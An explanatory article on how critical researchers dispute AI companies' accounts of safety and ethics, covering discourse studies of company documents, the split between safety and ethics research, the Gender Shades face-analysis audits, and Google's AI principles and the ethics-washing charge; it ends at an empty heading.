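# How critical researchers contest the AI industry's definitions of safety and ethics

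## What AI companies mean by safety and ethics, and who disputes it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) explain how they keep it safe and ethical in statements of principle, rules for users, test reports on new models, and frameworks that name the dangers that would lead them to hold a model back. Few binding rules exist, so governments, journalists and researchers often base their own idea of AI safety on these documents. Since about 2018, a loose group of researchers, most of them outside the companies, has disputed the companies' accounts. They question which harms count as safety problems, who decides, and how much evidence a company owes the public before calling a system safe.

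Much of the dispute is about framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that settles in advance which problems, causes and remedies count. Suppose a man with chest pains asks a chatbot for advice, the chatbot tells him he has indigestion, and he stays at home and has a heart attack. The company's engineers may call this a technical fault that more training will fix. Its lawyers may call it misuse, because the terms of service forbid medical use, and propose a clearer warning or better-informed users. The man's family may call it negligence, because the company knew people would consult the product about their health and sold it without testing it for that. They will want damages, and perhaps a regulator. All of these descriptions can be true at once, but whoever gets theirs accepted will have a large say in the remedy.

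*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a paper on risks that AI developers overlook, borrows the political scientist Deborah Stone's point that defining a problem is already a political act. Johnson and Verdicchio, whose work is reviewed in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), apply this point to AI. They warn that people who debate AI risk can mistake the choices of those who build and run a system for the machine's autonomy.

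AI safety, in the plain sense, is work on preventing harm from AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls this definition simple and appealing but argues that it fits badly with how people in the field talk about their own work. Companies often use the term mainly for work on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and critics object to this narrower sense. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, such as bias, surveillance, labour conditions and accountability. Its practitioners mostly study present harms, which AI systems and their makers already cause, rather than predicted ones. The most extreme predicted harm is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This worry is older than the AI industry. According to *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, the mathematician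 Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of their dominance nearer.

### The critics

Critical researchers study AI as a question of power, labour, discrimination and accountability as well as a technical one. They come from computer science, law, sociology, philosophy, information science and the social study of technology, and some from safety engineering, the discipline concerned with keeping aircraft and power stations safe. Their main meeting place is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which has run since 2018. The AI Now Institute in New York publishes policy research on the power of the companies that dominate AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, does AI research independently of the large companies.

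Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, explain why critical researchers spend so much effort on vocabulary in their introduction to a 2024 issue of the journal *First Monday*. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes them as saying that "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power". They add that mainstream computer science has no room to name this form of power.

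### What the companies write

Two recent studies apply that view to company texts. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) used critical discourse analysis, which examines what wording implies about who holds authority and who answers to whom. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic based on chatbot market share. They left out Microsoft, because its documents mostly addressed business customers, and Perplexity, because they regard it as a search engine. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and took the top 25 results, excluding marketing, duplicates and pieces by outsiders. They finished collecting the 75 documents in July 2025. The set contains 38 updates on policies and committees, 28 opinion or interpretive pieces and 9 help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed a list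 of codes from random samples, and one of them then applied it to the whole set to examine what the companies discuss under the heading of safety and how they discuss it.

De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, which looks forward, from accountability, the duty to explain and justify harm that has happened. Their clearest finding is that the companies claimed a lot of responsibility, but their documents were vague about who would face consequences after an injury. The companies promised testing before release and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weak points. They also assigned some responsibility to governments, civil society and users. Google, for instance, discussed the danger that users place too much faith in a system's answers.

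De and colleagues also found that the companies based their authority on the fact that they build AI. OpenAI wrote that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It appointed board members, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, to run its safety committee. The companies welcomed independent evaluators and some legislation, including duties to publish risk policies and test results, but they wanted outside oversight to be light. Anthropic asked for rules "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments not to change liability law until thorough research had shown that existing law fails, and held that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the vast majority of cases. The researchers conclude that the companies talk about participation while keeping the power to set priorities.

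The quotations support the finding on accountability better than the one on oversight. Companies that ask for narrow laws are still asking for some legal regulation, and Google conceded that leaving the most transformative uses of AI to companies alone "would be undemocratic". That concession, the advice on liability and the defence of self-regulation all come from one Google document, which is weak evidence of the company's general stance. The paper also has no comparison group, so its 75 texts cannot show whether AI companies spread responsibility more thinly in their public writing than drug makers or airlines do. The paper describes its readings as situated and not generalisable.

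*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, and found a form of the word "ethics" in 16 of them (3.8%). In 2024 the articles contained 687 uses of "safe" and related words, 386 of "risk" and 7 of "ethics". The article that used "ethics" most announced a new compliance officer, and the word came from his previous job title at Uber. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", 7 used the word in the text. It was more common in formal publications (31 of 180), and two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors.

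Wilfley and colleagues conclude from this that OpenAI engages in ethics washing, the use of ethics talk to look responsible and avoid binding rules, and that it "increasingly omits" an ethics vocabulary. Their own table does not show a decline. The word "ethics" is absent from the web articles of 2015 to 2018 and appears most often, though still rarely, in 2024. The counts are also raw totals, which rise when a company publishes more, and they do not separate a word's different meanings. "Policy" peaked in 2017 and 2018 because of its use in reinforcement learning, where it means the rule by which a program picks its next action. The counts still show that OpenAI uses "safety" far more than "ethics" in public. But this does not establish ethics washing, and OpenAI is an odd example of it because the company hardly ever uses the word "ethics".

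Neither study can establish what the companies do. De and colleagues acknowledge that they had no internal documents. A firm may write vaguely about accountability and still compensate people it has hurt, or describe testing in detail and not carry it out. Published documents are good evidence of what a company has told the public to expect, and so of what outsiders can hold it to.

AI companies do include discrimination in safety, though critics often write as if they left it out altogether. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical reports for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025, and found discrimination and hate speech among the main safety topics from the start. Harm from over-reliance, such as the loss of skills and addiction, was largely missing. Their bar was low, since a report only had to discuss a risk for it to count.

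Some companies have frameworks that commit them to act when a model reaches a certain level of danger. Silva (2026) reports in *Whose Safety?* that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discriminatory harm; the exceptions are Nvidia's and Cohere's. Companies do write about bias, but few have promised in these frameworks to hold anything back because of it, so the critics' complaint is stronger when limited to these commitments.

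### Two research communities

Research is also split between predicted and present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more intelligent than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the measure of its success. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use and draws on social theory and applied ethics. Ethics researchers ask whose goal a system is pursuing, while safety researchers tend to look for flaws in how the goal was specified.

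The AI safety field also had unusual institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They recruited and kept people through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022 the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, provided money on a large scale, and the community outlived the fund's collapse that same year. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by working outside academia, these researchers avoided its problems but may also have lost some of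 its strengths. The sources of the field's money help explain how one set of fears acquired forums, prizes and salaries so quickly, though they don't settle whether those fears are justified.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with people in their own group. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two such papers, linking any two who had written together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same group, a measure called homophily. Because the two groups are roughly equal in size, links formed at random would give about 50%.

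Of the ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and of those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher. Overall, 83% of ties were within a group. This is higher than either group's figure because a tie between the groups counts once in the total but is included in both groups' figures. For every tie between the groups, there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties are within a group.

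The calculation works only with two groups, but the researchers classify 51% of the people in the network as "mixed" because their papers contain keywords from both fields. The calculation must therefore either leave these people out or assign them to one side. The mixed category is broad, though, since a single keyword from the other field is enough to qualify. The researchers also found that 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, but this is less striking given that the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random.

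Co-authorship measures who works with whom, but people can also read, cite and learn from colleagues they never write with. The study leaves out journals, preprints and company reports. It also cannot show that hostility keeps the groups apart, because separate training and departments might have the same effect.

The divide looks milder when the content of the research is compared. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in their work, which safety researchers almost never do. But both groups worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and their abstracts have grown more alike over time, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose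 more similar.

Safety's share of conference papers has also grown, though the size of the increase depends on how safety is defined. Silva classified 69,290 papers and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share about ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard used a broader set of keywords and found a more gradual rise, from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025.

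Silva's paper is critical research, written to argue that AI safety ignores harm to Black people. It reports that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the study's definitions. It deliberately adopts the narrow definition of safety from company frameworks, classifies most work on social bias as ethics, and does not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, fewer than the usual image of the field would suggest. Most were about looking inside models, attacking them or training them to behave.

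Safety researchers work both inside and outside the industry, and some of the outsiders are among the companies' harsher critics. Ahmed and colleagues found members of the safety community in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their safety papers from university groups, independent nonprofits and a government institute as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its warnings about existential risk, has experts grade AI companies on both current harms and existential safety. In July 2026, Anthropic got the highest grade of nine companies, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers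 also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified levels of danger, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

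## Outside audits of commercial face analysis

In the 2010s, developers often reported a face recognition system's quality as a single figure, the percentage of test cases it got right. One system scored 97.35% on a well-known collection of celebrity photos, and its developers gave no separate scores by race or gender. About 77.5% of the people in that collection were men and 83.5% were white. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) doubted that such a score held for people the collection barely included.

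As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini began submitting photos of herself to commercial face analysis programs. Some failed to find a face, and the rest got her gender wrong, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, went on to conduct an audit, a systematic outside test of products already in use, with published results.

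The audits tested gender classification, in which a program labels a face male or female. This is a form of face analysis, which infers traits such as age or gender from a picture. Face recognition instead identifies the person, as when police compare a suspect's photo with a database of mugshots. Amazon later based much of its defence on this difference.

### How the first audit worked

Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women (4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government set), so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own. They collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the African and Nordic populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The politicians were also public figures whose photos anyone could use.

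Three people, including the researchers, labelled each face for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The researchers used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They avoided racial labels because skin colour varies widely within racial categories, which also differ between countries. They judged gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

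In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. None of the three had published accuracy figures for gender classification in its documentation, so the audit supplied missing information rather than refuting a specific claim. It found these error rates:

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
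|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A high overall score can hide errors like these. In a set of 1,000 faces with the same proportions as IJB-A, at the rates in the table, IBM's product would misclassify about 2 of the 594 lighter-skinned men, 14 of the 202 lighter-skinned women, 19 of the 160 darker-skinned men and 15 of the 44 darker-skinned women. The total is about 50 mistakes, so IBM could have advertised 95% accuracy for a product that misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. Even if it had misclassified all 44 of those women, its overall score would still have been 92%.

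Photo quality was an obvious alternative explanation, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the photos were consistent and the politicians' skin types varied most. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They were still careful about the cause, because darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

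### Naming the companies

Earlier studies had often kept vendors anonymous or tested only one. Buolamwini and Gebru named three competitors so that a company that did nothing would look bad beside a rival that fixed its product. They borrowed their disclosure procedure from computer security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw privately and give it time to respond before they publish. They sent the companies the results in December 2017, with rivals' names removed, and published the full results with all the names in February 2018.

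In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test to measure what that audit had achieved. They ran it in August 2018 with the same photos, which they had not given to any company. They also added Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition system to police, and Kairos, a small firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

All three of the original companies had released new versions. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

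The audit can't account for all of IBM's improvement, because IBM started work on its new model well before it received the results. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on the model for eight or nine months, which puts the start around the middle of 2017. Puri said the model "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper, although IBM had checked it against her test. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is also weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

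A third test, in October 2019, provided better evidence. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used photos of 80 celebrities to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which earlier audits had not covered. In gender classification, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai. In age estimation, Microsoft's and Amazon's gaps were about 29 points. This suggests that companies fix the specific task that outsiders have publicly criticized and leave others alone. However, three companies are a small sample, and the groups of celebrities differed in average age, which makes them harder to compare.

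### How IBM and Microsoft responded

IBM thanked the researchers and promised a more accurate service within weeks. It later released a database of a million face images, intended to help treat darker-skinned people more fairly, and told Insurance Journal that contact with Buolamwini had become "a very fruitful relationship" (*MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath*, 2019). The database created a new privacy problem because IBM had taken the images from the photo site Flickr, and neither the people pictured nor those who uploaded the photos had agreed to this use.

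In its statement to the MIT Media Lab, on the lab's *Gender Shades* page, Microsoft called fairness "a critical issue for the industry." In June 2018 it announced that it had revised its training and test data, begun collecting more images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It reported cutting error rates by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for women. The August retest confirmed a large improvement. Face++ had not replied to the researchers by early February 2018, yet its product improved almost as much.

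### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the second audit misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Wood argued that gender classification cannot show how well a system matches faces, because the two features use different technology and training data. He also objected that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user ignores an answer. Amazon told police to use 99%. Wood said the researchers had tested an outdated version. He said Amazon had run the latest one on more than 12,000 photos, with equal numbers of men and women from six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. A separate face recognition test, using parliamentary photos and a set of a million images, had produced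 no false matches at the 99% threshold.

Amazon was right that a 31% error rate in labelling gender does not mean that 31% of police searches will pick out the wrong person. Press coverage blurred the difference between labelling a face and identifying a person, as the think tank ITIF complained in *Note to Press* (2019), and the researchers had also used the phrase "commercial facial recognition products". Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

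Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a similar problem in face recognition. It tested 189 algorithms. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. This supports the auditors' general warning but doesn't establish an error rate for Rekognition.

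Confidence thresholds change results a great deal. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors measured 17.0%. IBM counted only answers with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer, as a customer who set no threshold would. The dispute over thresholds began in 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photos of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, according to BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018).

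But the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which Amazon held up as a good example, did not follow Amazon's advice on confidence thresholds. The office said: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." According to POGO's *About-Face*, Amazon had worked with the office on a system that listed the closest matches however low the confidence. The office said it treated matches only as leads and left decisions to officers, which is a real safeguard but a different one from the threshold Amazon cited in its defence.

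The complaint that the audit tested an old version was weaker. Amazon made its main improvements in November 2018, three months after the test, so the audit measured the product that police could buy at the time. Buolamwini added that some customers keep using old versions. The October 2019 results suggest that Amazon's gender classifier had improved by then.

In April 2019 a group of AI researchers asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Biometric Update reported that the group included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Their letter called Amazon's response "disappointing", according to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*, but Amazon continued to sell Rekognition.

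### The 2020 withdrawals

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. In June, IBM said it was leaving the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year. Microsoft said it would not let police use its face recognition until a federal law regulated it.

The protests best explain why the companies stopped when they did. The companies had known about the errors for more than a year. In that time, Amazon had defended its police sales, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that a ban on all government use would be "cruel in its humanitarian effect". By 2020 Microsoft had closed most of the gap the first audit found, so that gap can hardly have been its reason for stopping.

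The audits had still given campaigners published measurements to use alongside their moral argument when the protests came. Smith had cited Buolamwini's work in 2018 when he called for regulation. Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies, and Amazon shareholders cited it when they wanted the company to stop selling to police. IBM's case is less clear-cut, because it had removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, eight months before Floyd's murder. Raji and colleagues took the removal as a sign that audits had made companies wary.

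In May 2021 Amazon extended its pause "until further notice". The campaign group S.T.O.P., which had organised an *Open Letter to Amazon*, welcomed the extension but pointed out that it was not a ban. Amazon could resume sales whenever it chose, and Microsoft had tied its promise to a law that Congress might write loosely. These announcements do not show what any of the three companies allows in 2025 or 2026.

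### Whether accuracy was the right target

Some critical researchers and campaigners worried that audits would help the companies. A company told that its surveillance tool works badly on Black women can fix the tool, announce that it is fair and sell more of it. Written testimony to the House Oversight Committee warned that narrow standards could provide "checkbox certification" for systems that remained harmful, and called for a halt to face recognition in sensitive settings. A more accurate gender classifier may be no improvement for transgender and non-binary people, because it still sorts everyone into two categories by appearance.

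When asked in 2018 whether she wanted to improve face analysis, Buolamwini told the MIT Media Lab that authoritarian governments and aggressive marketers could abuse "even flawless" technology. The following year she asked Congress for a moratorium on police use. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) cited a report that IBM had given New York police a tool for searching video by skin tone. Making such a tool more accurate would make racial profiling easier.

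But the testimony also described harm caused by errors. Face recognition software had wrongly identified Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, as a suspect in Sri Lanka's 2019 Easter bombings. The police corrected the mistake, but she received death threats. Better accuracy would help people in her position even if it did nothing about surveillance.

The worry that audits legitimize face analysis is fair to the first audit, *Gender Shades*, in one respect. *Gender Shades* defined accountability as publishing error rates for each group and working to close the gaps, and it set aside consent and compensation. Those terms suited the companies, which could meet them with more data and better engineering. Two years later, Raji and colleagues warned against audits that "normalize tasks that are inherently harmful" and objected to bills in Congress that would have treated good test results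 as grounds for approving face recognition. In their view, test results can justify stopping a product but cannot justify its use.

They also found that publicity could make the next audit harder. After the second audit, Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall. IBM withdrew its public service, which kept developers from using a flawed product but also kept outsiders from testing a system that business customers might still have been using.

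## Google's AI principles and the charge of ethics washing

In June 2018 Google published a list of uses for which it would not build AI, one of the AI industry's best-known promises about future conduct. Outsiders can test a face classifier, but they have to wait to see whether a company keeps a promise like this. Google dropped the list in February 2025. By then critics had been accusing AI companies of ethics washing for years. The list is a useful test of that charge because both the promise and its withdrawal are on record.

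### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google provided software that picked out vehicles and other objects and tracked their movements, and its involvement became public in March 2018. The company described the uses as non-offensive, and Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons.

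In April about 3,000 employees replied in an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Global News printed in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They argued that the military could easily use the software to help with those tasks once it had it. They asked Google to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy against ever building warfare technology.

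Dozens of Google employees resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Outside researchers published a letter of support the same month. In *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* (2018), Casilli describes signing it at the invitation of Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California, San Diego. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the Maven contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published its AI Principles, as *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (Associated Press, 2018) reported.

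Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It set out seven objectives, among them social benefit, safety, privacy and the avoidance of unfair bias, and then four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
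- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The employees had asked for more than this. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It isn't clear that the list would have ruled out even Maven, because Google could argue that the principal purpose of software that labels trucks in drone footage is to analyse video. An employee could answer that the software directly facilitates injury as soon as an officer uses a label to choose a target, but Google would decide who was right.

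### The advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of outsiders that might have helped with such questions. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), Google's head of global affairs, named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on its discussions. Walker wrote that the council would offer diverse perspectives to inform the company's work, but he did not mention any power to stop a project. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), Google hoped the council would help it avoid press scandals, employee protests and legal trouble.

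Opponents protested the inclusion of another council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her record on transgender people. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it, saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company would find other ways of getting outside opinions. Protest had now changed Google's plans twice in a year, but this time it also removed the outside group that Google had chosen to advise it on applying the principles.

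### How ethics washing is supposed to work

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in May 2018. The argument is that a company that writes its own principles chooses which values count, and because no court or regulator enforces them, it also decides what they mean and how long they last. Even if everyone at the company is sincere, it still gains a reputation for responsibility, and lawmakers see an industry that seems to be dealing with the problem, so they put off a law or settle for a weak one.

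Wagner was most concerned about enforcement. He described a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, for which she blamed the British government. Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The charter was already law, so the Commission could have called for it to be applied to AI. He argued that restating rights as ethics produced "potential" rights that nobody could enforce in court.

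Ben Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics scheme seriously, rather than concluding that companies should give up on ethics. The scheme must involve the people affected early and regularly, have independent outside oversight, be open about how decisions are made, and set out a stable and justified list of standards. It must not substitute ethics for human rights, and it must state clearly what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

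In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked for 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argued that talk of ethical AI helps companies avoid bans. Ochigame distinguished between no legal regulation, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and strict rules that limit or ban a technology. In Ochigame's account, companies could accept either of the first two, and large firms might even prefer moderate rules because they can afford the staff to comply with them. When San Francisco and three other cities banned face recognition in 2019, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that included tests for bias.

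Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any such use, but the draft treated better data and safeguards as the solution. Joichi Ito, the head of the Media Lab, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". The final text did add that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention.

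These first-hand observations and internal emails are better evidence than most critics had. But Ochigame was involved in the dispute and had volunteered for a prison abolition group. Ochigame also acknowledged that none of the big companies in the Partnership sold these tools. That makes a commercial motive less likely in this case, though it may also have made a concession easier.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, made a similar charge as a member of the Commission's expert group. The group's 52 members spent nine months writing the guidelines, which Wagner had criticised in advance. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained. According to a student report by Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), *Big Tech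 Companies' Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology*, some members had wanted red lines against lethal autonomous weapons and social credit scores, but the group relabelled these as "critical concerns". In April 2019 Metzinger told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, Times Higher Education reported.

In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. They also didn't stop the EU from legislating. It adopted its AI Act in 2024, which bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, but exempts military systems. The guidelines may have delayed the law, but five years is not obviously slow for the EU, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without them.

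Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) examined what ethics statements leave out. In their study of OpenAI's language, Wilfley and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that value statements open up some conversations and close off others, especially those about justice. Google's principles fit this description. The employees had asked whether the company should be in the business of war at all, and Google answered with criteria for judging one application at a time.

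### Ethics work inside a company

Any effect principles have comes through the staff whose job is to apply them. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed such staff in Silicon Valley and called them "ethics owners". In company language, someone who "owns" a project coordinates it across departments but does not usually have sole responsibility for it. An ethics owner therefore has to persuade product teams that have their own deadlines and managers. The work tends to become checklists, reviews and meetings. Wilfley and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence that companies treat responsibility as process management rather than as a moral limit.

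Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes a process for reviewing products and services, meant to encourage "thoughtful consideration of tradeoffs", and gives two cases as illustrations. Such a process can catch a badly designed product before release. It is less suited to deciding whether to sell to an army, because the people who run the reviews work for the executives who want the contract. Still, review processes are not a sham in themselves. Hospitals and airlines also rely on checklists and reviews to prevent harm, although outside inspectors can check whether they follow them.

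### Industry money in universities

Many of the academics who might provide an outside check on the companies receive money from them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares this funding with the tobacco industry's support for research. It argues that the funding gives companies a socially responsible image, influence over universities' events and decisions and over the questions scientists ask, and a way to find sympathetic academics.

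To measure how common funding from large technology companies was, researchers searched public information, such as CVs and personal web pages, for faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They estimated that 58% of the faculty working on AI ethics had received such funding. Hassanpour and colleagues report that all but one of the major workshops on AI ethics or fairness had at least one organiser with a connection to these companies.

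These figures show that industry money was widespread at four leading universities, but not how it affected the research. Finding that out would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, or following the same researchers before and after a grant. A yes-or-no count also gives a small award from years ago the same weight as a laboratory's main source of income. The tobacco comparison implies intent as well. Historians can establish the tobacco companies' intentions because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal papers, but few comparable documents about technology companies' grants are public.

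Abdalla and Abdalla argue that a company doesn't need to pressure researchers if it can choose whom to fund, because it will tend to pick projects that fit its view of ethics. Ochigame gives the example of Cynthia Dwork, lead author on a founding paper about algorithmic fairness, who had long worried about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft encouraged the research because the company was developing an advertising system and wanted it to be free of regulatory problems. Ochigame does not doubt her sincerity, but says the work got support because her interests coincided with Microsoft's.

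Some of the companies' harshest critics have also taken money from them. Microsoft gave Data & Society its first grant, and Microsoft, Google and DeepMind helped to fund AI Now. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the conference that became FAccT. Buolamwini and Gebru published their audit of Microsoft's face analysis there while Gebru worked for Microsoft. Funding therefore does not always prevent criticism, but these cases don't show which studies nobody proposed because no funder would have paid for them. The 2020 figures also predate most of the recent growth in safety research and cover only ethics, so they are a poor guide to who pays for either field in 2026.

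### In defence of ethics, and of principles

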